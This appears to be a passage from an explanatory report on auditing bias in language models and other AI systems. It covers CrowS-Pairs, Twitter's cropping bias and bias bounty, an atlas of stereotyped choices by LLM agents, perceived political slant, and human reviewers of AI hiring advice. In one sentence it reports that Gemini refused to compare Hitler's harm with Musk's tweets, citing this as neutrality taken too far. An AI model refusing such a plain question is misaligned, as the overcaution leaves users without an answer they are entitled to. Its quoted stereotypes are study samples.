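Crowd workers can also write the material for testing a model. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had them write 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine types of bias, including race, religion, age and disability. Each worker wrote a sentence that expressed or contradicted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then copied it and changed only the words that identify the group. In one pair, John runs into an old football friend in one sentence and Shaniqua does in the other.

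The researchers paid at least $15 an hour, far more than Hu and Strout had paid. To reduce repetition, they offered optional opening lines from stories and paid a $1 bonus for every four examples that each covered a different type of bias. In early trials without the bonus, they could not get examples of all nine types.

Five other workers then checked each pair. Nangia and colleagues also counted the pair's writer as a sixth person who approved it. They kept a pair if at least three of the six considered it valid and its two sentences minimally different, and if those who approved it also agreed on the type of bias. A pair could therefore be kept with the approval of only two of the five independent reviewers. This process removed 490 of the original 2,000 pairs, and the researchers dropped two more for technical reasons.

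The test applies to masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. For each sentence, the software hides one shared word at a time and records how probable the model considers it, given the rest of the sentence:

score(S) = sum of log P(u | all the other words in S), over every shared word u

If two shared words have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 in one sentence and 0.4 and 0.2 in the other, the scores are −2.30 and −2.53, so the model gives the first sentence the higher score. The formula leaves out the probability of the words that differ, because "John" is more common than "Shaniqua" and would give its sentence an advantage unrelated to stereotypes. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher score. A model without these stereotypes should score 50%. Three widely used models scored higher: BERT 60.5%, RoBERTa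 64.1% and ALBERT 67.0%.

These overall scores are well above 50%, but some results for single types of bias are less certain. BERT's score for age was 55.2%, based on 87 pairs. With so few pairs, a model with no preference could easily score that high by chance. The score also counts a tiny preference the same as a strong one, so Nangia and colleagues also measured how large the preferences were. ALBERT had the largest preferences and the highest bias score.

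A more basic problem is that some pairs don't measure what they should, including two of the nine the paper prints as illustrations. In one pair, the first sentence says that "People from the Middle East" smell strongly of perfumes, and the second begins "People from the Canada". The word "the" appears in both sentences, so it counts towards the score, but it is very likely before "Middle East" and very unlikely before "Canada". A model that knew English grammar but no stereotypes would probably prefer the first sentence, and the test would record this as bias.

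In the pair chosen to illustrate disability, the first sentence is a claim that mentally ill people love to torture people, and the second makes the same claim about "White people". The natural comparison would be people without a mental illness. Because the pair mixes disability with race, a model's preference for one sentence could reflect its associations with either group.

These two examples don't show how common such faults are. In the researchers' own comparison, new reviewers approved 80% of a sample from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of a sample from StereoSet, a similar test set that another team built with crowd workers. The bias scores reported on CrowS-Pairs are only 10 to 17 points above 50%, so faulty pairs could change them noticeably if most of the faults favoured the same side.

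A test set written and approved by people needs checking before anyone relies on its scores. A grammar checker could find some errors, such as "the Canada". But deciding whether White people are a suitable comparison for people with a mental illness takes a reviewer who understands what the pair is supposed to measure. That reviewer's approval should not carry the same weight as the writer's own.

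## Users and crowd workers as auditors of language models and image systems

Once a company releases a system, far more people see its results than any research team could recruit, and some of them use it in ways the developers never tried. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. The team learned only after the release that the software was also labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

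Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday auditing" for when people notice, investigate and try to explain harmful behaviour in a system they were using anyway. Nobody recruits these reviewers or sets them a task. Usually someone notices a strange result and tells others, who suggest and test explanations, and sometimes the company makes a change in response.

### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In 2018 Twitter began using a program to crop photographs for previews. The program had learned from eye-tracking data to predict where people look first, and it centred each crop on the point it scored highest. In September 2020 a researcher, Colin Madland, posted a picture of a Zoom call with a Black colleague to show that Zoom had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed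 only him.

Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. After someone suggested that the algorithm was reacting to McConnell's red tie, the preview still showed McConnell even with the men's ties switched. Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

Swapping positions and ties is sensible experimental practice because it changes one thing at a time. But each test used only one pair of photographs, and people are more likely to share striking results. Another user ran 92 trials with a standard collection of faces on a white background, and the algorithm chose Black faces more often than white ones.

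Twitter had looked for this kind of bias before launch and found none. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the company compared 200 pairs of faces for each pair of groups. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it can easily miss a modest preference.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a much larger test for the company. They joined randomly chosen photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. The table shows the results from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), converted so that 50% means no preference.

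| Groups compared | Chosen more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The users were right that the algorithm had a racial preference, although it was much weaker than the most popular examples suggested. Some had also reported that the algorithm favoured men, but it did not do so on these photographs.

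Even the result for race depended on how Yee and colleagues ran the test. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. They suspect that the algorithm responds to contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, while the user's 92 trials used light backgrounds and produced the opposite result. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity.

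A small difference in scores can also have a large effect, because the crop always follows the single highest-scoring point. If two faces score almost the same, the preview still shows only one, and everyone who posts that picture gets the same crop.

Another complaint concerned how the algorithm cropped women's bodies. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat had posted a picture of two women and two men, and the preview cut off both women's heads but neither of the men's. Yee and colleagues tested 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. The crop missed the head in at most three photographs from each group, usually landing instead on something like the number on a sports jersey. However, each photograph showed only one person, so the test did not cover group pictures in which the crop has to leave something out.

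Yee and colleagues also argue that a low rate of such crops would not rule out harm. Someone who sees a woman's body without her head cannot know that a jersey number caused the crop, and the picture can demean her whatever the cause. This problem would remain even if the rates were equal for women and men. In May 2021 Twitter stopped cropping standard-sized photographs in its mobile apps, having concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop their pictures.

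### What the bias bounty found

Twitter then invited outsiders to look for other faults through a bias bounty, modelled on the rewards that companies pay for finding security flaws. The bounty ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Tech Brew (2021) reported that participants received the cropping code and that the prizes totalled $7,000.

The winning entry showed that the algorithm tended to favour slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the second-placed entry showed that the algorithm rarely chose people with white hair in group photographs, and the third showed that it favoured English text over Arabic in memes. Another entry showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. Collier (2021), in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*,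 adds that the algorithm tended to pass over people who wore headscarves or used wheelchairs.

The prize list partly reflects what Twitter wanted to find. The company assigned different points to different kinds of harm, focusing on stereotyping and other harms of portrayal, and also graded participants' explanations of why their findings mattered. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objects that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already have tested by posting pictures automatically. Opening the program that ranks posts or matches users with advertisements would have been a more serious test.

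### How much users miss

The bounty gives some idea of which biases ordinary use had failed to bring to Twitter's attention. The algorithm had been cropping photographs for about three years, but the complaints that Twitter investigated were about race and gender. In a week of organised searching, the bounty's participants also found biases involving age, disability, religion and language. They may have missed others, so this list is a minimum.

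User reports can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is or what share of faults users notice. Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases through news and social media, so biases that went unnoticed or undiscussed were unlikely to be included. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes research on how users find harms that expert-led audits miss. That research helps explain the successes, but successful cases alone can't be used to estimate how often users miss faults.

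In nine of the 15 cases, the "everyday" users who began the audit were researchers, programmers, engineers or technology entrepreneurs. One of them, David Heinemeier Hansson, noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score. As a married couple, they could compare limits. A cardholder who knew only their own low limit would have had nothing to compare it with, and a job applicant rejected by screening software has the same problem.

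Public attention to users' claims of bias is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints led to wide publicity and almost 700 lawsuits, but they never proved the bias. Users of Booking.com correctly worked out that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still received 2.5 out of 10, but the site had no forum where they could discuss it, and few people outside heard about it. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

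Two complaints about Twitter's image cropping drew very different responses. Few people joined the one about women's heads, which came 20 months before the other. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations, including the greater attention to racial justice in 2020, but leave the question open. A company that relied on public complaints would have learned about the later problem quickly but heard very little about the earlier one.

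### An atlas of everyday decisions

Software can search more evenly than users do, but it produces more results than anyone can investigate. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to have software find disparities and people decide which ones to examine first. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping and booking travel for people. An agent might choose a cheaper flight with two stops because of an assumption about the user's background that it never states.

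The researchers wanted to look beyond familiar areas such as hiring, so they started from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts daily life into 17 broad domains and 465 activities. They paired 268 activities with each of race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote a short situation and two reasonable actions. In one situation, you arrive early for a job interview and can join two other applicants' conversation or sit apart.

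GPT-5.4 then wrote 20 personas for each of six racial groups, three gender identities and five political ideologies. It gave each persona a name, background and personality, and chose an action as that persona. The researchers calculated the demographic parity difference, here the difference in how often an action was chosen between the group that chose it most and the group that chose it least. They kept the case if this difference was statistically significant.

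The situations were not supposed to hint at which groups the researchers were comparing. For example, the researchers excluded one that contrasted "exploring international foods" with "browsing local products". Two researchers read each situation without knowing whether it was about race, gender or politics, and re-examined it if both guessed correctly. After these checks, 506 cases remained, covering all 17 domains.

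Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. Native American and Pacific Islander personas tended to avoid apps and forms, very conservative personas preferred paper, and non-binary personas preferred privacy. In nearly half the cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice. Real groups are rarely this uniform, so unanimity is a sign of stereotyping even when the general tendency has some basis in fact.

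### What 506 cases can and cannot show

The atlas does not estimate how often agents are biased, because the researchers were looking for disparities. They instructed GPT-5.4 to find situations in which a model's associations might lead to different choices. If a situation produced no significant difference, the software reported the result to GPT-5.4 and prompted it for a new situation, with up to three attempts per pairing.

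The researchers did not adjust the 5% significance threshold for these repeated attempts. With three attempts, a pairing with no real difference has about a one in seven chance of passing by luck. That would produce at most about 115 cases from 804 pairings, so luck may explain some of the atlas but cannot explain most of it.

Another difficulty is how GPT-5.4 wrote the personas. The prompt required it to include something about the question the situation raised, which in one case was "Which name tag do you use for the class tonight?" A persona's description could therefore already contain the answer. The stereotype would still have come from the model, but mostly when it invented the person rather than when it acted for them. A real agent usually works from a user's messages and history, and may have to infer the user's background.

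The researchers repeated 306 cases with two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, using the personas that GPT-5.4 had written. The groups' choices followed a similar order in 93% and 94% of the cases, respectively. This agreement shows that the models interpreted the personas in a similar way, but not that they would have invented the same stereotypes.

### Ranking the cases from paired choices

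The researchers recruited 500 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, showed them two cases at a time, and asked which should have priority in a review of AI bias. The participants made 8,010 choices about 306 cases, with six cases for each combination of domain and type of group. Most cases appeared in slightly more than 50 comparisons.

Counting how often each case won would be unfair to those that happened to face strong competition. The researchers therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. It gives each case a score and assumes that

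chance of choosing A over B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the scores of the two cases. With equal scores, each case has a 50% chance. With scores of 0.5 and 0, the first has a 62% chance. Software adjusts all the scores until they fit the actual choices as closely as possible, so beating a highly rated case counts for more than beating a weak one. The researchers also pulled the scores slightly towards zero, to keep a few lucky wins from sending a case to the top.

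When different participants saw the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. A majority could still have preferred one case in each pair, because a 62% to 38% split on every pair would produce about the same rate of agreement.

Pooling the choices revealed some of these majorities. Thirty-six cases ranked clearly above average and 34 clearly below. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, an average of 17 cases stood out, compared with 70 in the real data. The ranking therefore contains real information, although perhaps a quarter of the 70 stood out by chance. The other 236 cases were not clearly different from average, so a difference of 20 places in the middle of the list means very little.

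| Situation | Largest difference between groups | Gap | Rank out of 306 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview | 13 of 20 Pacific Islander personas joined the conversation, and no White or Asian ones did | 0.65 | 1 |
| Getting treatment for a rash | 18 of 20 Asian personas booked through an app, and no Pacific Islander or Native American ones did | 0.90 | 12 |
| A stranger at the door | 16 of 20 female personas set off a siren, and 3 of 20 male ones did | 0.65 | 29 |
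| Organising household tasks | All liberal and very liberal personas used shared reminders, and no very conservative ones did | 1.00 | 80 |
| Choosing a name tag | All non-binary personas made their own, and 10 of 20 male ones did | 0.50 | 276 |
| Arriving at a fishing tournament | 17 of 20 Native American personas went to the visitors' tent, and 4 of 20 Hispanic or Latino ones did | 0.65 | 278 |
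| Reading a bedtime story | 17 of 20 very conservative personas read the extra page, and 8 of 20 liberal ones did | 0.45 | 306 |

### What raised a case's priority

Three cases in the table have the same gap of 0.65 but rank 1st, 29th and 278th. Across all the cases, gap size correlated with priority only for political ideology, and modestly (0.26). The correlations for race and gender identity were 0.04 and 0.06. Every case had passed a significance test, so participants never saw a trivial gap. They might have paid more attention to size if some of the gaps had been tiny.

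A case's broad domain, such as work or childcare, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, and high-priority cases appeared in 16 of the 17 domains. Participants often said that the situation had decided their choice, but they evidently meant its details rather than its domain. Audit rules that cover only certain areas, such as hiring, would therefore leave out many of the cases these participants wanted someone to check.

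Unanimity mattered more consistently. Participants gave higher priority to cases in which every persona in a group made the same choice, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the gap. One participant objected that all the non-binary personas were on one side. High stakes also raised priority, as when a participant chose the rash over the name tag because irritated skin could signal illness. Together with the size of the gap and the type of group, these factors explained 30% of the variation in priority, and some of the rest is noise.

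### Stereotypes that seemed believable

The first 199 participants also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers analysed 451 usable explanations. Many people considered whether the difference was plausible, and often let it pass if it seemed realistic. They tended to object when race, gender or politics seemed irrelevant to the decision, or when the result contradicted their expectations.

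As a result, some stereotypes went uncriticized. In the case of the stranger at the door, one participant objected that the AI made women seem frightened, while another wrote that it "definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren. In another case, male personas called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did. One participant treated this departure from the stereotype as the fault, doubting the figures because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

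Thirteen explanations, from eight people, endorsed a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and nine, from seven people, rejected a difference because it contradicted one. These small shares don't measure how common such reasoning was, because the explanations covered only 102 of the 306 cases and people may not write down every belief that affects a choice. Although the instructions made clear that the cases were simulations, 45 explanations treated the results as claims about real groups.

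The question participants were asked probably contributed to this. Unlike the workers in the embedding studies, who reported society's stereotypes, they had to judge what deserved attention, so their own beliefs had more influence on their answers.

Gender identity cases received the lowest priority overall, even when a group was unanimous. The study doesn't establish why, but some participants found the non-binary personas' choices natural, including making their own name tags, and one suggested that such people might feel safer in their own cars because of discrimination. A sympathetic explanation like this can be reasonable for one person, but a model that applies it to everyone in a varied group is still stereotyping them. Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their explanations about race, but only 7% of those about gender identity.

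The low ranking doesn't show that these cases are harmless. Participants had to choose one case from each pair, so the ranking measures relative priority, and they were not a representative sample of the public or of the groups concerned. Pooling can also hide a minority's views, depending on how researchers choose reviewers and combine their answers.

### Perceived political slant

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant in language models by asking people whether they saw any. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model had written each answer.

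Hiding models' names matters because a model's reputation can affect how people respond to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message said it was biased against the participant's party.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive evidence, since they had less reason to complain about answers that leaned their way. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. That ratio makes the difference seem larger than it is, because Google's average was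 statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and almost any slant is several times a number close to zero.

The ranking of the models later changed. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a repeat of the study with models released by late summer 2025, in which people saw Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning. Gemini was the only major model they did not see as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted.

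Asking thousands of people is expensive, so companies have used language models as graders instead. Hall objects that these graders often disagree with the public, and that a company's model may not detect its own slant. Graders can also disagree with each other. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that two grader models seemed to weigh the same instructions differently, with Claude placing more emphasis on whether both sides received answers of similar substance and quality. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content.

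The public's ratings don't necessarily measure bias. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike by giving everyone the same answer on the death penalty, while most readers see that answer as favouring one party. The ratings also depend on where readers place the political centre. An answer that Americans consider left-leaning might seem ordinary in a country that abolished the death penalty decades ago.

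Hall defends using readers' judgments to assess models on the grounds that contested political questions have no objectively neutral answer, so no better standard exists. This argument is convincing for questions about values but weaker where the facts are clear. Hall himself warns that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted. He also cites an example of neutrality taken too far, in which Google's Gemini declined in 2024 to say whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more.

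Readers' perception that an answer is slanted is better evidence of bias when someone can point to what the answer leaves out. Readers rated one answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. The answer supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable, but did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. A model that regularly omitted one side's main arguments would be treating the two sides differently, whatever readers thought of its tone.

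A later test by the *Washington Post* checked this more directly. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers of the six models tested. Newer versions have since replaced both, but the result for Gemini matches how readers had perceived earlier versions.

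## People who review a model's individual decisions

Many organisations rely on a recruiter or loan officer to check each of a model's recommendations before it takes effect. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

### The legal duty of human oversight

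The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that employers use in hiring decisions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also requires that the people overseeing them be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

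These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law extended the deadlines for high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

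Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, but a reviewer can also err by overruling a fair recommendation because of a personal preference.

### Professionals who knew that their AI could discriminate

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, looked for both failures in an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

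Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Those with a model saw its grades alongside each applicant's details. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on theirs would not.

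The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant had a clear lead in the model's overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The advice still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with similar details. The fair model's advice removed this preference, and the generic model's advice reversed it. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals followed the generic model so loosely that their choices were presumably less biased than its grades, but reviewers can pass on part of an AI system's bias even when they distrust it.

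Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. In their data, these preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups. Participants seem to have had the same preferences whatever advice they received, so a fair model could not remove them. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study with a similar result, in which reviewers chose from gender-balanced lists. Gender bias fell in some professions but persisted in others where the reviewers had strong preferences.

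Money may explain why the warning had so little effect. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well at the adding task or returned more money, and most would have earned significantly more by following either model completely, so even someone who recognised the discrimination had a financial reason to accept it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI system. A warning is unlikely to achieve much if the reviewer's employer rewards ignoring it.

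### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

Participants followed the AI much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study of 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each person had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed who was paying attention. Names and student or cultural associations indicated each candidate's race.

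Participants first made a choice without AI. They then made three more with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced for one choice, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third. To set a realistic level of moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank résumés and measured how often White candidates ranked higher. They reversed these rates for some participants, so that the AI favoured non-White candidates.

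The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants chose more White than non-White candidates. High-status jobs included nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
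|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it in roughly 85% to 90% of cases.

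However, the four main candidates were equally good, and choosing three meant that one racial group had to get two places. Participants needed some way to break the tie, and they could use the AI's recommendation to do it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would have accepted a weaker candidate on the AI's advice. The result is still worrying because employers often have to choose between candidates of similar quality, and a small bias in the same direction each time can add up to a large disparity.

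The participants were also less careful than an employer would hope, choosing the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 decisions. The researchers excluded those choices, and another 429 decisions because of an error in how often the simulated AI had recommended each group.

People who called the recommendations unimportant resisted only some of them. When the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status ones, their choices moved by an average of 4 percentage points compared with having no AI. When it did the reverse, their choices moved by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is easier to spot when it matches a familiar stereotype. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the finding is consistent with the crowd experiments on word embeddings, where paid workers were best placed to recognise well-known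 associations.

According to the university's summary, bias dropped by 13% when participants began with an Implicit Association Test about race and social status. The paper supports a weaker claim. The order of the tasks affected how choices differed between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons was statistically significant. The effect was also on participants' choices in general, so it isn't evidence that taking the test first made them better at resisting biased advice. Their test scores did not help predict their decisions either.

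### Teachers and harsh marks

Reviewers can fail to correct even an obvious mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list showing which were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, worth 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, worth 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had.

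They measured the error that remained as

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.38 when the mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 when it supposedly came from an AI, a raw difference of about 14%. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics, specialisms and locations raised the estimated difference to 0.30 points, or 22%.

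For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.93 when the marks were labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when they were labelled as an AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range for the adjusted effect was −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could still have mattered. A combined analysis confirmed that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

Even when teachers were reviewing a colleague's mark and had a list of the correct answers, they left nearly half of a three-point error in place on average. Labelling the mark as AI-generated made this problem slightly worse. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is misleading, because the teachers rated AI graders less favourably than human ones and deferred to them more only when the mark was harsh.

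The reason for this difference is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how competent the teachers thought the AI was. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so the teachers may partly have been justifying their choice. The effect appeared among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but the estimated differences between groups were too imprecise to be sure of.

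The experiment compared no social groups, so it is about error rather than bias. Its findings would be relevant to bias if an AI system marked one group's work too harshly, because teachers who deferred to it would leave that group with lower marks, but nobody tested this.

### Too much reliance and too little

Reviewers can give an AI system's advice too little weight and still check less carefully because of it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), online fact-checkers also gave AI predictions too little weight, but they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

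An AI's errors can mislead people even in tasks they find easy. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments where participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no mistakes on most images, but an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of image led them to misclassify that kind more often. Telling people about the risk helps them notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about possible errors said they had detected some, compared with 82% of those who had not. But noticing an error is only part of a reviewer's job, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study knew about the discrimination in advance.

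### Recruiters who searched after seeing the AI's list

Evidence from real recruitment looks more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled at the Danish portal Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the software suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could skip this list and search the database themselves, or assess it and then search for more people. They contacted about 23 candidates per job.

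The researchers measured gender balance as the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, so a ratio below 1 means women had the lower rate. To see whom the AI would have selected alone, they took its top suggestions for each job, matching the number of candidates recruiters had contacted.

| Group of candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top AI suggestions, without human review | 0.699 |
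| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the AI's list after review | 0.791 |
| Found by a recruiter's own search after assessing the list | 0.876 |
| All contacted when recruiters assessed the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters' selections were most balanced in the searches they made after assessing the AI's suggestions. Including the people they chose from the AI's list lowered the ratio, but it was still higher than for recruiters who had skipped the list. The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, but that figure covers only the later searches. Its table gives 0.041 for everyone the recruiters contacted.

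Recruiters did not see candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth or gender. Jobindex had removed names and photographs from the search results in 2021 and stopped asking new job seekers for their gender. Hiding these details makes the improvement harder to explain. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but recruiters would have had to guess gender from clues such as education and previous jobs. For the analysis, the researchers inferred missing genders from first names.

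Some of the improvement may come from closer matching to the job. The ratio rose from the CVs recruiters viewed to those they opened, and again to the candidates they contacted, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to greater scrutiny. But it also rose without human involvement within the AI's list, from 0.642 for all 100 suggestions to 0.699 for the top ones. Narrowing a list to the strongest matches therefore seems to improve the balance even if nobody considers gender.

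The biggest difficulty is that recruiters decided for themselves when to use the AI, often according to the industry or how hard the job seemed. Kaya and Bogers make this worse by counting every CV available online that month as qualified in this comparison, although they favour comparing only qualified candidates. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, those jobs would have had a lower ratio whether or not the AI helped.

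The jobs where recruiters used the AI were probably easier to balance from the start. The software produced suggestions for every job, including the ones where recruiters skipped the list. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.699 across all jobs and 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters assessed them. This implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 for the skipped jobs, though this is only an estimate because ratios don't average exactly. Human review can't have caused the difference of about 0.03 between the assessed and skipped jobs, which is most of the size of the 0.041 advantage.

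The ratio was 0.791 for candidates whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list, compared with 0.710 for the AI's top suggestions. This is more convincing evidence of the value of human selection because both figures come from the same jobs, but it doesn't show that recruiters recognised any bias. They also didn't remove it entirely. In a separate analysis that compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of the categories.

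More balanced lists did not appear to discourage candidates. The ratio for a job had a very weak positive correlation (0.067) with the share of contacted candidates who replied positively. Jobindex didn't know whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether the balance lasted to the final decision.

### An audit of a CV sorter

Some systems leave the decision to people and only suggest what to read first. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits one that the Dutch academic jobs platform AcademicTransfer offers to hiring committees. A committee member labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the software reorders the rest. The committee is still supposed to read every CV.

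The researchers tested the software on 300 invented CVs, half of them relevant to the job. A committee reading in the suggested order would find 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the CVs, close to the best possible 47.5%. In an arbitrary order, it would have to read 95% of them. The researchers then found that the language model used to write the CVs had made the stronger ones longer, so sorting by length alone would have put all 75 of the best candidates first. They generated new CVs of similar length, and the software did about as well.

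To look for bias, the team replaced candidates' names with others that suggested a different gender or ethnicity. Scores changed by an average of about 0.6 points out of 100, similar to the effect of changing a phone number. The software is supposed to remove names before scoring, but middle initials, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", had caused it to miss some surnames. After a fix, it removed 96.6% of surnames. It is designed to keep the names of universities, which can also hint at a person's background.

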